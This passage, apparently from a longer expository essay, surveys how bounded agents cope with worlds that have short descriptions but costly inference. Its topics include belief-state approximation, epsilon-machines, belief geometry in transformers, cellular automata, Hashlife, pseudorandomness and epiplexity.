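Even a trivial question, such as whether a graph has any links, can be hard to answer from the circuit alone. A list of the links would show the answer at once. But the circuit could create links from a node only when the digits of its number satisfy a formula, so checking whether any links exist may be as hard as working out whether the formula can be satisfied.

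Problems that are already hard become harder when a circuit describes the graph. One example is deciding whether we can colour the nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour, which is NP-complete when the graph is given as a list. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that for graphs given by circuits, such problems become complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This class contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so a solution may be exponentially long.

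The proof builds on the ordinary proof that colouring is hard, which translates the steps of a computation into pieces of a graph. Each piece has the same simple form, and its links depend on only a few details of its position. A small circuit can therefore generate a graph that encodes an exponentially long computation, just as a short program can generate the copies in a recursive model. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these problems, whereas for NP-hard problems this remains a conjecture.

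Cozman and Mauá find a similar pattern in probabilistic models. In their example, each student in a class is a fan of a band with probability 0.2. A student considers another a friend if both are fans, or if some other link exists, which has probability 0.1. The probability that one student considers another a friend is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9 = 13.6%. Learning that Ann considers Bob a friend raises the probability that Ann is a fan from 20% to 41%. The calculation is the same in a class of two or two million, because the rule involves only Ann and Bob.

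Rules with phrases such as "there is" or "for every" can involve the whole population, and their cost depends on what grows:

- If only the population grows, models with at most two placeholders take polynomial time.
- If the agent's observations grow too, the problem can be as hard as deciding whether more than half of all choices satisfy a logical formula, even with the rules fixed.
- If the rules can also grow, and can relate any number of individuals at once, the problem is as hard as an exponentially larger version of that decision. It provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

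These results assume that the input is as long as a list of the population, which Cozman and Mauá compare to having a mailing list with everyone's name on it. If the agent knows only that a city has fifty million inhabitants, the input for the population is an eight-digit number, and the number of steps in a fifty-million-step calculation is exponential in the number of digits. When they measure difficulty relative to this shorter input, growing sets of rules can reach the highest level of difficulty even if the rules mention only properties of single individuals.

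A bounded agent in an enormous world should use the second measure. A short program can specify that there are 10⁸⁰ particles, but an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of particles would take too long to finish. The agent would need a formula that avoids adding up every case, or an approximation that considers only the most probable cases.

### When no program can compute the answer

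For continuous quantities, there may be no algorithm for inference. Ackerman and colleagues give a simple example. A program tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the program picks a fraction from a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, and if it lands tails, it picks a random point from the whole interval, which is almost certainly not a fraction. Someone tells us the number one digit at a time and asks how the coin landed.

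The correct answer is heads if the number is a fraction and tails otherwise. But any finite string of digits could begin either kind of number, so we can never be sure of the answer, however many digits we read. Still, for any error rate above zero, we can write a program that is wrong no more often than that.

Their main construction rules out even this, using Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Ackerman and colleagues number all programs and choose one at random, with low numbers more likely. They then generate a number *X* between 0 and 1 in binary, with one digit for each step of the chosen program. Each digit is a fair coin toss while the program runs. When it halts, the next digit is 0 with probability 2/3, and all later digits are fair again. A computer can produce as many digits of *X* as anyone wants, because the first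 thousand digits require running the chosen program for at most about a thousand steps.

Now suppose we learn *X* and want to know the probability that the computer chose a particular program. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the program's original probability by a factor measuring how well it explains *X*, then rescale so the probabilities add up to one. If the program never halts, the factor is 1. If it halts, the factor is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on whether the biased digit is 0 or 1. The exact conditional probabilities would therefore reveal which programs halt. Since no algorithm can decide this, none can compute the probabilities. Ackerman and colleagues prove that every algorithm must fail on at least a sixth of the possible values of *X*, weighted by probability.

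This doesn't affect an agent that observes only finitely many digits. It can run the random process repeatedly, keep the runs that match its observations, and count how often each program appears among them. Icard describes a general version, which takes a program and any computer-checkable observation with positive probability, and produces a program for the conditional distribution. The answer is then computable but may take a long time to reach, because only about one run in a million matches 20 given binary digits of *X*, and about one in a billion matches 30.

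Measurement errors can also restore computability. Suppose an instrument adds a random error that doesn't depend on anything else in the model. Ackerman and colleagues prove that the conditional probabilities given the reading are computable if the error's probability density is computable and bounded. The agent can then calculate a finite probability density for the reading given each possible true value, and apply Bayes' rule. Many real measurements have errors of this kind.

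However, an agent can't use noise to recover the exact answer. As the noise shrinks, the conditional probabilities approach those for a perfect measurement, but no algorithm can always work out how small the noise must be to reach a given accuracy.

Exchangeability also helps here. Suppose a program generates an endless exchangeable sequence, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Freer and Roy showed how to turn the program into an algorithm that computes the distribution of the hidden bias given the tosses so far. Their method also covers many models with an unlimited number of hidden quantities, including some where the usual form of Bayes' rule doesn't apply because the necessary densities don't exist.

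## How much must an agent remember once it observes?

An agent that observes its world continually can't keep every observation, but it usually doesn't have to, because it can keep its belief state instead. If the world's next state depends only on its present one, the belief state contains all the information that past observations provide about the future. To update it, the agent first uses the model's rules to work out how the world may have changed, then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation.

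The trouble is that a very short model can lead to an enormous belief state.

### Thirty machines in a row

Suppose a factory has 30 machines in a row, and a breakdown in one tends to cause a breakdown in the next. The chance that a machine is out of order an hour from now is 1% if it and its left neighbour are both working, 10% if only the neighbour is broken, 80% if only the machine itself is broken, and 90% if both are. These four numbers cover the whole row, because every machine follows the same rule, as in a dynamic Bayesian network. (The first machine has no left neighbour, so we treat it as if it had one that always works.)

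If the machines' states are independent at first, the agent needs only 30 numbers, one per machine for the chance that it is broken. An hour later, machines 7 and 8 are correlated, because the earlier state of machine 7 affects both. After two hours machines 7 and 9 are correlated, and after 29 hours the first and last machines are too. The agent can then no longer split its beliefs into separate parts, and an exact belief state may need a probability for every combination of working and broken machines, which takes 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, or about 1.07 billion.

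This happens in most models of this kind. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013; first published in 1998) gives an example with only a few arrows in which all the variables are fully correlated by the third time step, or by the second if the agent makes an observation at each step. According to *Discovering the Hidden Structure of Complex Dynamic Systems* (2013), the variables are almost always fully correlated, even in highly structured processes.

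The agent could avoid the huge table by storing its initial beliefs and a log of its observations. These determine the belief state exactly when combined with the rule, and at first the log is tiny compared with a billion numbers. But the log grows every hour, and the agent has to work through it again whenever it needs an answer.

### Dropping the correlations

Boyen and Koller suggest that the agent drop most of the correlations after every update. For example, it could divide the 30 machines into six groups of five, keep the joint probabilities within each group, and treat the groups as independent. Each group needs 2⁵ − 1 = 31 numbers, so the whole belief state takes 186. A standard inference algorithm can do the update without writing out the full table.

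Each round makes the agent's beliefs slightly wrong, and the next update starts from those wrong beliefs, so the errors might build up until the beliefs are useless. Boyen and Koller prove that they don't, as long as the world is random enough. They measure the error by relative entropy, which compares the exact belief state *p* with the approximate one *q*:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

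It is zero if the two are identical. The proof depends on how quickly the world forgets its past. Take two different starting states and compare the predictions they give for the next step. The mixing rate γ is the amount of probability that these predictions have in common, for whichever two starting states have the least in common:

$$\gamma = \min_{i,k} \sum_j \min\big(P(j \mid i),\, P(j \mid k)\big)$$

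For example, a machine has a 1% chance of being broken in an hour if it and its neighbour are working now, and a 90% chance if both are broken. The two predictions overlap by 1% on "broken" and 10% on "working", so γ is the sum, 0.11.

Boyen and Koller show that one random step reduces the relative entropy between any two belief states by at least a fraction γ. Taking in an observation doesn't increase it on average. If dropping correlations adds an error of at most ε each time, the expected total is at most

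$$\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon + \dots \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

however long the agent runs. With γ = 0.11 and an error of 0.001 per step, the total stays below about 0.009.

This calculation doesn't work for the whole row because γ is then tiny. The predictions from "all 30 working" and "all 30 broken" overlap by less than one part in 100 billion. Boyen and Koller get a better figure by using the independence of the groups in the agent's beliefs, even though the groups aren't independent in the exact beliefs. Suppose each group depends on at most *r* groups and influences at most *q*, counting itself. Errors then shrink at a rate of at least (γ/*r*)^*q* per step, where γ is now the smallest mixing rate of any group. If every machine is its own group, the rate is at least (0.11/2)², or about 0.003, so the total error stays below about 330 times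 the error per step.

Mixing makes the correlations that the agent dropped irrelevant without restoring them, because the state of the machines a week ago hardly affects their state today. In a world that doesn't mix, dropping a correlation can cause errors indefinitely. Suppose somebody locked a letter and a key in the same safe, and the agent knows that it was one of two safes but not which. If the agent drops the correlation between the letter's location and the key's, it may still look for them in different places a year later. Here γ is zero, and the theorem gives no bound on the error.

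The theorem also limits only the average error over the observations the agent might make. After a very unlikely run of observations, the agent's beliefs may be badly wrong for a while, though mixing shrinks that error too.

Boyen and Koller tested the method on a model of freeway traffic with ten variables in the belief state, and on a model of a water purification plant with eight. Both models are small enough to compute the exact beliefs for comparison.

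| Model and grouping | Average error | Speed-up over exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, two groups of five, following the diagram | 0.0006 | 15 times |
| Traffic, those groups split further into 3, 2, 4 and 1 | 0.015 | 20 times |
| Traffic, groups of 3, 3 and 4 that ignore the diagram | 0.13 | 20 times |
| Water plant, three separate groups | 0.006 | 31 times |
| Water plant, three overlapping groups | 0.0015 | 13 times |

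A relative entropy of 0.0006 means that the agent's probability for any event is off by at most about 1.7 percentage points, while a relative entropy of 0.13 allows errors of up to 25 points. So the agent has to choose its groups well, keeping together variables that strongly affect each other. The errors in the traffic model didn't grow over a run of 1,000 steps, and in one run with two groups of five they peaked at 0.065.

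The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the two groups of five, it guarantees only that the mixing rate is at least 4 × 10⁻⁸, which would allow the total error to reach 25 million times the error per step. The theorem explains why errors stop growing, but only the experiments show that they stay small, and the models tested were far smaller than an agent's world.

In some worlds the agent can keep separate beliefs without error. The machines' states become correlated because they affect each other in ways the agent doesn't see. Suppose instead that a broken machine could affect its neighbour only by setting off an alarm, and the agent hears every alarm. It could then keep exact beliefs with one number per machine. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues prove the general result in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). If the parts of a world evolve separately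 given what the agent has observed, beliefs about them that start independent stay independent.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) apply this to two agents who respond to each other's actions. Someone watching a chess game, for instance, can keep separate beliefs about each player's plans, because the players influence each other only through moves that everyone can see. But an observer whose record lumps different actions together may not be able to keep these beliefs separate.

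### The least memory that predicts perfectly

An agent doesn't always need a full distribution over the world's states. If two histories lead to the same predictions, it can forget which of them happened. We can therefore ask how small the agent's memory can be while still allowing perfect prediction.

The simplest setting is a hidden Markov model. It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. If the observer's belief in state *i* is *b*(*i*) and the next symbol is *x*, the new belief in state *j* is

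$$b'(j) = \frac{\sum_i b(i)\, P(x, j \mid i)}{\sum_{i,k} b(i)\, P(x, k \mid i)}$$

A standard example, the simple nonunifilar source, has only two hidden states, A and B:

- From A, it always emits a 1, then stays in A or goes to B with equal chance.
- From B, it either emits a 1 and stays in B, or emits a 0 and returns to A, with equal chance.

After a 0, the observer knows that the source is in A. After one more symbol, which must be a 1, A and B are equally likely. After a 0 and then *n* ones, the probability of A is 1/(*n* + 1). To see why, suppose this holds for some *n* and another 1 arrives. The probability that the source emits this 1 and ends up in A is half of 1/(*n* + 1), and the probability that it emits the 1 and ends up in B is 1/2, because both A and B lead there half the time. The ratio is 1 to *n* + 1, so the new probability of A is 1/(*n* + 2).

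Only B can emit a 0, and it does so half the time. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore

$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)}$$

which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. It approaches 1/2 but never reaches it. Every value of *n* gives a different prediction, so an observer who wants to predict perfectly can never treat two values as the same. The source has two states, but a perfect predictor needs infinitely many.

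These classes of histories are the causal states of computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that James Crutchfield and Karl Young began to develop in the 1980s. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, not just for the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a fresh random bit. Suppose an observer doesn't know where in this cycle the process began. After either 01 or 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbol after that must be 0 if the observer saw 01, but is 1 with probability 3/4 if the observer saw 10.

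The causal states and the rules for moving between them form the ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts the process perfectly using only information from the past. In our two-state example, its states are the possible values of *n*, which increases by one after a 1 and returns to zero after a 0.

Tracking infinitely many states takes little memory on average, because the observer only has to store the current value of *n*, which is usually small. The run of ones after a 0 reaches length *n* with probability (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ, so an efficient code needs only about 2.7 bits, averaged over a long time, to record the count.

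An agent with a fixed amount of memory can stop counting at ten, which requires only 11 states. When the true count is higher, it predicts a 0 with probability 10/22, or about 0.455. The correct probability is always below 0.5, so the error is less than 0.05. Counts above ten occur at only about 0.3% of steps. The agent loses almost no accuracy by forgetting higher counts, because the correct predictions converge as the count grows. It would lose much more if the source emitted a special symbol after exactly a million ones.

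### Memory for an agent that acts

An ε-machine is for an observer who only watches. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) extends the idea to agents that act. It starts from an agent's interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. The agent can't distinguish two worlds with the same interface, however clever it is, so a world model only has to reproduce the interface. The paper's main tool is the transducer, a hidden Markov model with inputs, whose state and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the outcome and the next state.

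Suppose a music player holds 20 rock songs and 20 jazz songs in random order, and reshuffles them when it reaches the end. A listener can press "next" or "reshuffle", and notices only the genre of each song. The songs can be in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ different orders. But to predict the genres, the listener only needs to know how many songs of each genre have played since the last shuffle, and these counts have only 440 possible combinations. The best predictor of the music player therefore has far fewer states than the player itself, unlike the best predictor of the two-state source, which has more than two.

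Rosas and colleagues reduce a model by merging states that behave in the same way, a method called bisimulation. Starting from two different models of the same interface may give two different results, neither of which can be reduced further by merging. Merging can also stop before reaching the smallest possible model.

A model is predictive if its states contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and outcomes provide. Merging the states of such a model always leads to the ε-transducer, the version of the ε-machine for an agent that acts. It puts two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities of future outcomes for every sequence of future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that the ε-transducer is unique, apart from the names of its states, and that no predictive model of the interface is smaller. If two agents with the same interface both predict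 perfectly, their memories must therefore distinguish at least the histories that the ε-transducer distinguishes, even if the agents describe the world in different terms.

Smaller models exist, but their states are harder to interpret or use. In the two-state source, knowing that the present state is B reveals more about the next symbol than any history could. Those two states are enough to generate realistic data, but an agent that sees only the data can't work out which state the source is in.

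Allowing negative probabilities can sometimes reduce the number of states a model needs even further. Suppose a quizmaster announces his answers to two yes-or-no questions, and a contestant then asks him one of them. An ordinary model needs four states to store the answers: yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no. But the predictions for no–no equal those for yes–no plus those for no–yes minus those for yes–yes. The chance of a "yes" to the first question, for example, is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. So a model can leave out the no–no state and represent it by giving yes–no and no–yes a weight of 1 each and yes–yes a weight of −1.

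Rosas and colleagues show that efficient algorithms can reduce any model of this kind with finitely many states to the smallest possible size. However, nobody can run such a model as a simulation that moves from one definite state to another, because a state can't occur with probability −1. They find a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, because the smallest model may have states that mean nothing on their own, while the model that shows what an agent could learn may be much larger.

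The paper is for engineers who want to test AI agents in simulated worlds before releasing them. Engineers who only need tests that take little compute can use the smallest model, but those who want to know what the agent could have learned need the ε-transducer. They may also want to run the model backwards from a bad outcome to find its causes. This is always possible with a hidden Markov model, but only with some transducers once the agent's actions affect the world.

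### Belief states inside transformers

These results describe perfect predictors. Several groups have looked for belief states in transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one. At each position it has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer adds to.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. The three probabilities in a belief state sum to one, so we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points form an intricate fractal. The researchers fitted a linear formula from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and its output closely reproduced the fractal, although the network had learned only to predict the next symbol.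 The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to other sequences.

That experiment can't separate beliefs from predictions about the next symbol, because in this process each determines the other. Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between these beliefs closely matched the distances between the network's representations of them, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Distances between next-symbol predictions matched much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The representations therefore included information that was relevant only to later symbols. This information was spread over several layers, and the final layer contained only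 part of it.

Transformers can also learn to keep separate beliefs. Shai and colleagues combined five independent processes into one stream of 432 tokens, with nothing to show that each token had five parts. A joint belief state would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate ones would vary in 10. In the trained network, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, the network still learned separate beliefs first and added the missing correlations later. This resembles Boyen and Koller's method, except that nobody programmed the network to drop the correlations.

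Ehrlich and colleagues found a separate belief about each agent in transformers trained on two interacting agents, with an R² of at least 0.992 for each. When they replaced the network's belief about one agent with a different belief, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, so the network was using these beliefs to make its predictions. The replacement didn't work for every process they tried.

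These networks were all small and trained only on data from simple, known processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models trained on ordinary text. They gave each one 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, with no explanation. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear formulas could recover the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions, the predictions shifted to match.

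The predictions of the model that Balcells and colleagues study most closely were typically only about as accurate as those of a rule that uses the last three to five letters. The researchers found signs that the network's internal numbers contained better predictions than its output. They had also chosen the 40 processes partly because the language models could predict them well. Although the researchers could change the parts of a belief that don't affect the next letter, they couldn't establish whether the models use those parts for later predictions.

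Natural text is a harder test because nobody knows its hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, with a 5% chance at each token of moving to a neighbouring one. A smaller transformer then learned from the text alone. The R² between its beliefs about the current direction and those of an ideal observer was 0.49. Its beliefs identified the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

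Most of that fit doesn't depend on learning how the hidden state changes. A second transformer was trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so it could not learn the order of the ring. Its R² on the original text was still 0.41. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to what the first network learned about the ring. The two networks did equally well on the part of each text before the first change of direction, where the order of the ring doesn't help.

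These experiments don't show how a network updates its beliefs. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes how a transformer could approximate the updates for a hidden Markov model. The transformer would combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A trained transformer may use a different method.

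The experiments also don't show that belief states reduce a transformer's memory use. A standard transformer stores results for every earlier token in its context, so it can use that history directly as well as summarize it. An agent that can't keep its whole history would have to rely on the summary.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend to beliefs about the real world. Shai and colleagues point out that exact beliefs about natural language, or even a board game, would have more dimensions than the residual stream. If large models represent such beliefs at all, they must compress them, and researchers can't check the compressed beliefs against the exact ones, because calculating those takes too much computation.

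## What if the short description takes too long to run?

An agent may be unable to predict the future even if it knows the world's present state perfectly and has an exact model of the world that fits in a few bits, because the model takes too long to run. Cellular automata are the standard example.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the next value for each pattern, so it takes eight bits to write down. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, and each gets its number from reading its eight bits as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

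| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the row is 0001000, with zeros on either side. The 1 is in the middle of the pattern 010, so it stays 1. The cell to its left is in the middle of 001 and the cell to its right is in the middle of 100, so both become 1. The remaining cells are each in the middle of 000 and stay 0. The new row is 0011100, and the one after that is 0110010.

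An agent can find the value of one cell after *t* steps by working through a triangle of earlier cells, which takes *t*² look-ups in the table, or a trillion for a million steps. Some rules have shortcuts. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value at every step, so after a million steps a cell has the value that started a million places to its left. No comparable shortcut is known for rule 30.

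### Remembering the future of repeated blocks

A rule without a formula for its future may still produce patterns that repeat. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes an algorithm, now known as Hashlife, that uses this repetition. It works on the Game of Life's grid of black and white cells.

Hashlife divides the grid into four squares, divides each of those into four, and so on. If two squares of any size have the same contents, the computer stores the contents once and points to that copy from both places. A program reuses a submodel in the same way, but Hashlife finds the repeated parts automatically.

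The algorithm also stores the future of each block's center, so it computes it only once. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so an 8 × 8 block determines its central 4 × 4 square two steps later, whatever surrounds the block. For a 16 × 16 block, the algorithm looks up the 4 × 4 results for nine overlapping 8 × 8 blocks and joins them into a 12 × 12 square, two steps ahead. It then looks up the results for four overlapping 8 × 8 blocks within that square and joins them into the central 8 × 8 square, four steps ahead of the start.

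Doubling the block's width therefore doubles the number of steps the computer can jump, and each new block takes 13 look-ups. A block about four trillion cells wide gives a jump of about a trillion steps. If the pattern is regular enough that each size has at most 1,000 different blocks, the whole jump takes roughly half a million look-ups.

Hashlife can simulate exponentially many steps in linear time, according to *Get a Life*, a web page with a working version. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes running patterns for trillions of steps and reports that people have used the algorithm to study large patterns that simulate computers. The results are exact, and the agent can look at one distant place and time without writing out the rest.

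Hashlife can reuse little of its work on random patterns. A random grid of 1,024 × 1,024 cells contains 16,384 separate 8 × 8 blocks, but there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible blocks of that size, so almost certainly no two in the grid match. The computer must calculate nearly every block's future and use memory to store results it never uses again. A random pattern in the Game of Life often settles into small, repetitive objects, so Hashlife may start to help later, but it may never help much under a rule that keeps producing new patterns.

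### Data that looks random to every fast observer

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. Cryptographers design these generators so that nobody can find a pattern in the output in a reasonable time. One way to build a generator is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the secret key. JAX, a software library for machine learning, produces its random numbers this way.

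Suppose an observer is given either a generator's output or real coin tosses and has to tell which. The generator is secure if no polynomial-time test (one whose running time is at most a fixed power of the seed's length) does noticeably better than guessing. Equivalently, no such test can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Ordinary programs are tests too. If a sorting program ran measurably slower on pseudorandom numbers than on real random ones, its running time would distinguish the two.

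If the seed is 256 bits long, an observer with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) seeds and find the one that fits. At a billion billion seeds per second, trying them all would take about 10⁵⁹ seconds.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying large primes may be one. Proving that secure generators exist would also prove that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, which is also unproven.

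### Structure and apparent randomness

The description length of a world's history has two parts, the bits for the law and the bits that the law leaves unexplained. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues added a time limit. Let *X* be the data, which may vary from run to run, and consider only programs that can calculate the probability of any possible data, and generate samples, within *T* steps. The best program is

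$$P^* = \underset{P \text{ runs within } T}{\arg\min}\ \Big\{\, |P| + E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, and the expected number of bits it leaves unexplained is the data's *time-bounded entropy*:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big]$$

Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can use, and time-bounded entropy measures how random the data still looks. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 scores low on both. (Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, also use the word for something else, the mutual information between an agent's state and its environment's hidden structure.)

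Suppose a secure generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the output with a short program and the 256-bit seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the output has nearly the maximum entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity. So a deterministic program can greatly increase apparent randomness, even though it cannot increase ordinary entropy.

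They also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as data gets longer, if one-way functions exist. But the theorem guarantees only logarithmic growth, about twenty bits for a million bits of data. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments.

The time limit covers running the program but not finding it. If the generator always used the same seed, the best program would contain that seed and leave nothing unexplained, even though no observer could have worked out the seed from the data. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly describes epiplexity as a static measure of how much structure is available, and studies what it takes to acquire that structure in a finite time.

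### Three rules with different results

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how many bits it would take to describe what they had learned. Their simpler estimate adds up how much higher the network's error was during training than at the end. If the error falls steadily from 1 bit per cell to 0.6 bits over ten million cells, the estimate is two million bits. The estimate is zero for a network that never improves and close to zero for one that finds a simple pattern immediately.

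A more rigorous estimate counts the bits needed to guide a second network through training on samples from the first. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither provides a signal that takes little compute and could directly guide a network's training.

In one experiment, small transformers saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities for 100 million predicted cells under each of three rules:

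| Rule | How training went | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 54, a cell changes its value whenever at least one of its neighbours is 1. This produces small patterns that move along the row and collide, so the future is partly predictable. All three rules take eight bits to write down, so we can infer little from a rule's length about what a network can learn from its results.

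These measurements come from small networks, and the formal definition would give different answers. A short program can compute all 48 steps exactly for any of the rules. For 100 million cells, it needs about five billion look-ups, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a minute. With that much time allowed, all three rules have low entropy and low epiplexity. The networks had at most nine layers and had to give the final row without writing down the rows in between, which makes 48 successive steps hard to carry out. So the experiment shows only that rule 30 looks random to these networks, and a different fast observer might still be able to predict it. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cover only one kind of network, though they expect this to leave most comparisons between datasets unchanged.

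### Predicting in the harder direction

The order in which an agent learns things can also affect how random they look. With unlimited time, predicting *X* and then *Y* given *X* leaves the same total entropy as predicting them in the other order. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for polynomial-time observers if *Y* is a one-way function of *X* that only rearranges the possible strings. *Y* is easy to compute from *X*, but predicting *Y* first and then *X* leaves extra entropy that grows faster than any multiple of the logarithm of the string's length.

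They tested this with eight steps of rule 30, which they say is believed to be one-way. Their networks learned to predict the later row perfectly from the earlier one, but their predictions in the other direction were always imperfect.

However, whole rows of rule 30 are easy to reverse with an ordinary program. A cell's new value is its left neighbour's old value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. So if we guess two adjacent cells of the old row, we can work out the others one at a time, moving left around a ring. There are only four possible guesses, and we can discard any that don't match up when we return to the start. Repeating this eight times recovers the possible starting rows. The theorem is sound, but the networks' failure doesn't show that rule 30 is an example of it.

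In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues tested whether a network must learn more than the program that produced its data. They ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, hid up to five of the starting cells, and had a network predict the final row one cell at a time. The program that made the data only had to apply the rule and delete some cells. The network had to account for the 2ʰ possible combinations of *h* missing cells and rule some out as it saw more of the final row.

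The networks eventually reached the best possible predictions, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of missing cells. Finzi and colleagues say this is consistent with the networks trying every possibility. The measured epiplexity also rose when cells were missing.

The running time doesn't have to grow exponentially here, though. After four steps, each cell depends on only nine starting cells, so message passing along the row can compute the exact probabilities for a long missing stretch in time proportional to its length. The network might need a different method for long stretches, and the experiment stopped at five missing cells, where trying all 32 possibilities still takes little compute.

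A second version used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol affects the chances of the next. The network received the next-symbol probabilities for some symbols, and it learned both to use these and to estimate the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher than when the network received all or none of the probabilities, because each of those cases needs only one method.

Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictive model can be than the program that generated the data, even if the observer has more time than the generator.

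### When a longer model is better

An agent that can't run the rule for long enough may do better with a longer model. In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell away diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, it will be 250,000 cells further along each axis after a million steps. An agent whose model includes this pattern can work that out with one division instead of simulating a million steps.

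The agent also needs to know what happens when objects collide. If it tracks ten kinds of object, and each pair (including two of the same kind) can meet in 50 ways, it needs 2,750 entries for the collisions alone. The table for the rule itself takes only 512 bits. An agent with unlimited time could work out every collision from the rule, but a bounded agent could use more memory to save time, running the rule once for each new kind of collision and storing the result, much as Hashlife does.

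Finzi and colleagues tested this with rule 54, run for 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first predicted intermediate rows, which they could use to predict later ones.

When the networks had little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total description. With more computation, its epiplexity rose, which suggests that the networks were learning more about the moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, networks that predicted 16 rows, each four steps after the last, did better. Their total description length and epiplexity both fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Networks that predicted two, four or eight rows had no advantage over direct prediction.

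Finzi and colleagues infer from these totals what the networks learned. Their account of gliders and collisions is plausible, but they haven't confirmed it by looking inside the networks. They also formally define this kind of emergence. It occurs when two observers, one with much less time than the other, need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the one with less time needs more to predict many steps. That difference must also grow without limit as the world gets larger. They expect the Game of Life to meet this definition, because larger grids contain more kinds of object worth knowing about, but they say this will probably be hard to prove.

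The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. That search would take far too long, so AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, uses a neural network with tens of millions of parameters to judge positions and suggest moves.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crises. A learner that sees only prices may have to discover mechanisms such as forced sales that drive prices down further. Giving it the simulator's code can greatly reduce the data's epiplexity, but only if the learner has time to run the code. Similarly, an agent that knows rule 54 may still need its table of collisions if it doesn't have time to run the rule.

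### Simple rules for large blocks

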